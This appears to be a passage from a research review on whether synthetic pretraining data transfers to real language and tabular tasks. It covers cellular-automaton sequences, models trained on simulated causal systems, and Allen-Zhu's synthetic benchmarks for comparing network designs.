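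Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained for longer in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update according to the state of their neighbours. They used a 12 × 12 grid in which each cell had ten possible states, with a small random neural network as the update rule. Each sequence used a new rule, so a model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the sequence well. In effect, each sequence came from a small causal system with a new mechanism.

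The researchers kept only sequences that were fairly hard to compress, trained models on 164 million tokens of them, and then trained those models on web text, mathematics or code. In the main tests, with 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters, their final perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 4 to 6 per cent lower than that of models that started from random weights. They also reached the other models' final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The gain did not change consistently with model size. On one web corpus it rose from 4 per cent at 1.6 billion parameters to 6 per cent at 3 billion, but on another it fell from 8.6 per cent at 400 million to 5.8 per cent at 3 billion.

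The gains in reasoning varied. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent.

Resetting the attention weights before training on text removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. The automaton-trained models also had 22 times as many attention heads that matched repeated patterns as randomly initialised models. This shows that training on automata can produce a component of in-context learning, but showing that this component explains the gain would require a comparison with text-trained models.

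These results are good evidence that some of what a model learns from artificial sequences is useful for text, but they are not yet evidence about what models learn from web text itself. The benefit might arise because models learn something from the automata that they learn slowly or hardly at all from web text. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, training first on 164 million automaton tokens helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, although the web pages were more like the later training text, so a source can be useful without resembling the text that follows. To find out what models learn from web text, researchers would have to remove the relevant structure from that text and train again, or find the same mechanism in a model trained only on web text.

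### Models trained only on simulated SCMs

Some models for tables of numbers are trained entirely on simulated SCMs, so they provide another test of transfer. *LimiX* (2025) describes a model trained to fill in hidden cells in tables sampled from such systems. The model takes a real table as a prompt and needs no further training. On most of the 11 benchmarks, it was the only model that consistently beat AutoGluon, a program that trains and combines several models for each new dataset. This is strong evidence that training on simulated causal systems can prepare a model to make predictions about real data. But filling in a missing value requires only associations, so these results don't show that the model can predict the effect of an intervention.

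*Do-PFN*, the model that Robertson and colleagues trained on simulated interventions, does attempt this. In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) extended it into TabPFN-CFM, which can also predict the causal graph, answer counterfactual questions and use a known graph if there is one. The table gives the mean squared error of predictions about interventions, so lower is better. The T-learner is a standard method that fits separate predictors to treated and untreated cases.

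| Model | Simulated SCMs with new types of mechanism | Amazon sales | Law school admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | 0.909 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| Do-PFN | 0.966 | 0.593 | 0.900 |
| TabPFN-CFM | 0.765 | 0.455 | 0.904 |
| TabPFN-CFM with the graph | 0.739 | 0.463 | 0.896 |

The first column shows that TabPFN-CFM can handle mechanisms of a different mathematical form from those in its training data. The other two columns are less convincing as tests on real systems. Their correct answers came from DoWhy, a causal-inference program that generated them using accepted causal graphs, rather than from experiments. A model trained on SCMs may have an advantage when the answers come from another SCM. On the law school data, TabPFN-CFM without the graph was no better than *Do-PFN*. Supplying the graph raised its error on counterfactual questions from 0.124 to 0.145, although Zhu and colleagues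 prove that a correct graph cannot make an ideal predictor less accurate.

Transfer to real systems also depends on which SCMs the experimenter simulates. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* notes that existing models of this kind differ mainly in this choice. For example, CausalPFN builds its training cases partly from real tables, using random columns as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. This makes the numbers more realistic, but the causal relation between them is still invented.

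*Do-PFN* and TabPFN-CFM receive complete rows of numbers and train on exact outcomes of interventions. Web text rarely contains either, so their success is only weak evidence of what a language model learns from prose.

### The *Physics of Language Models* experiments

The most thorough comparison of small synthetic tests with real pretraining is about network design. In the paper series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) defends synthetic pretraining by criticising the usual academic alternative, which is to compare designs by training models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. At that scale, changing the random seed can move accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, as much as many reported improvements. Web text also mixes many skills, so a lower loss may reflect better memorisation rather than better reasoning. Allen-Zhu compares synthetic tasks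 to the frictionless planes of physics, which remove complications to isolate one effect.

He built five tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. In one, the prompt lists links between nodes, and the model has to follow several links without writing out intermediate steps. In another, it must list everything a given node depends on in a directed acyclic graph. The others test how many invented facts a model can store, whether it can do arithmetic with stored facts, and whether it can learn a nested grammar. The training data contain many examples at every level of difficulty, so that models with fewer than 100 million parameters can learn each skill.

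These tasks led Allen-Zhu to add "Canon layers", which mix each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it. The tasks also suggested weaknesses in linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. In Allen-Zhu (2025), a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, he checked these predictions by training 64 models on web text. The largest runs cost about $100,000 each, 100 to 1,000 times as much as a synthetic run.

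| Prediction from the synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches a more elaborate one | Yes, but within the noise | Yes, on the benchmark average |
| Linear models are worse at finding facts in the prompt | Some evidence | Yes |
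| Linear models learn to follow several links more slowly than transformers | All models fail | Almost all models are still near chance |

Canon layers were a clear success. In every setting, the worst run with them had a higher benchmark average than the best run without them, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The improved design also changed the position encoding, which may account for some of the gain. If Allen-Zhu had stopped at 100 billion tokens, he might have concluded that the synthetic prediction was wrong. The later runs used more and better text, so he can't tell whether the quantity or the quality made the gain visible.

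The prediction about following links remains unconfirmed. In the real-text test, the model is given the birth years of three people and told that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. It must then give the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years would score 33 per cent. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did noticeably better, at about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researcher mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text. Yet much smaller transformers had learned to follow links almost perfectly from synthetic examples. A transformer can therefore learn very little of this kind of ability from a trillion tokens of web text, even if it could learn it from suitable data.

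Allen-Zhu concludes that the synthetic tasks are more informative for comparing designs than real pretraining at an affordable scale. He is right that two models scoring near chance on a skill may still differ in how well they could learn it. But near-chance scores don't confirm what the synthetic tasks predict, and larger models might behave differently.

Other researchers doubt that synthetic tests reflect real use. *CoPE* (2026) compared ways of handling long prompts and found that all of them scored almost perfectly on two synthetic recall tests at lengths of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, despite large differences on real tasks. It calls such tests poor proxies for real performance. This criticism is about synthetic tests of models trained on text, not about synthetic training, but Allen-Zhu found a similar problem. All the models he tested scored at least 99.4 per cent when they had to find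 an artificial sentence about a "magic number" in 500 tokens of other text, but some linear models scored as low as 72.5 per cent when they had to find an ordinary statement of someone's birth year. He suggests that the artificial sentence is easy to find because it stands out. Synthetic tasks therefore need to be hard enough to reveal differences between models, and they must not contain a cue that real text lacks.

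Allen-Zhu's successful predictions were about which network learns better from the same data. Experiments with causal graphs usually compare how much a given network learns from different data, and the evidence that such results carry over is mixed. The bracket language that worked best for Hu and colleagues at 160 million parameters also helped at 1 billion. But Vashishtha and colleagues' training on stated causal rules improved Llama's scores on outside benchmarks only unevenly, and when OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI on another model, most of the expected differences did not appear in realistic tasks.
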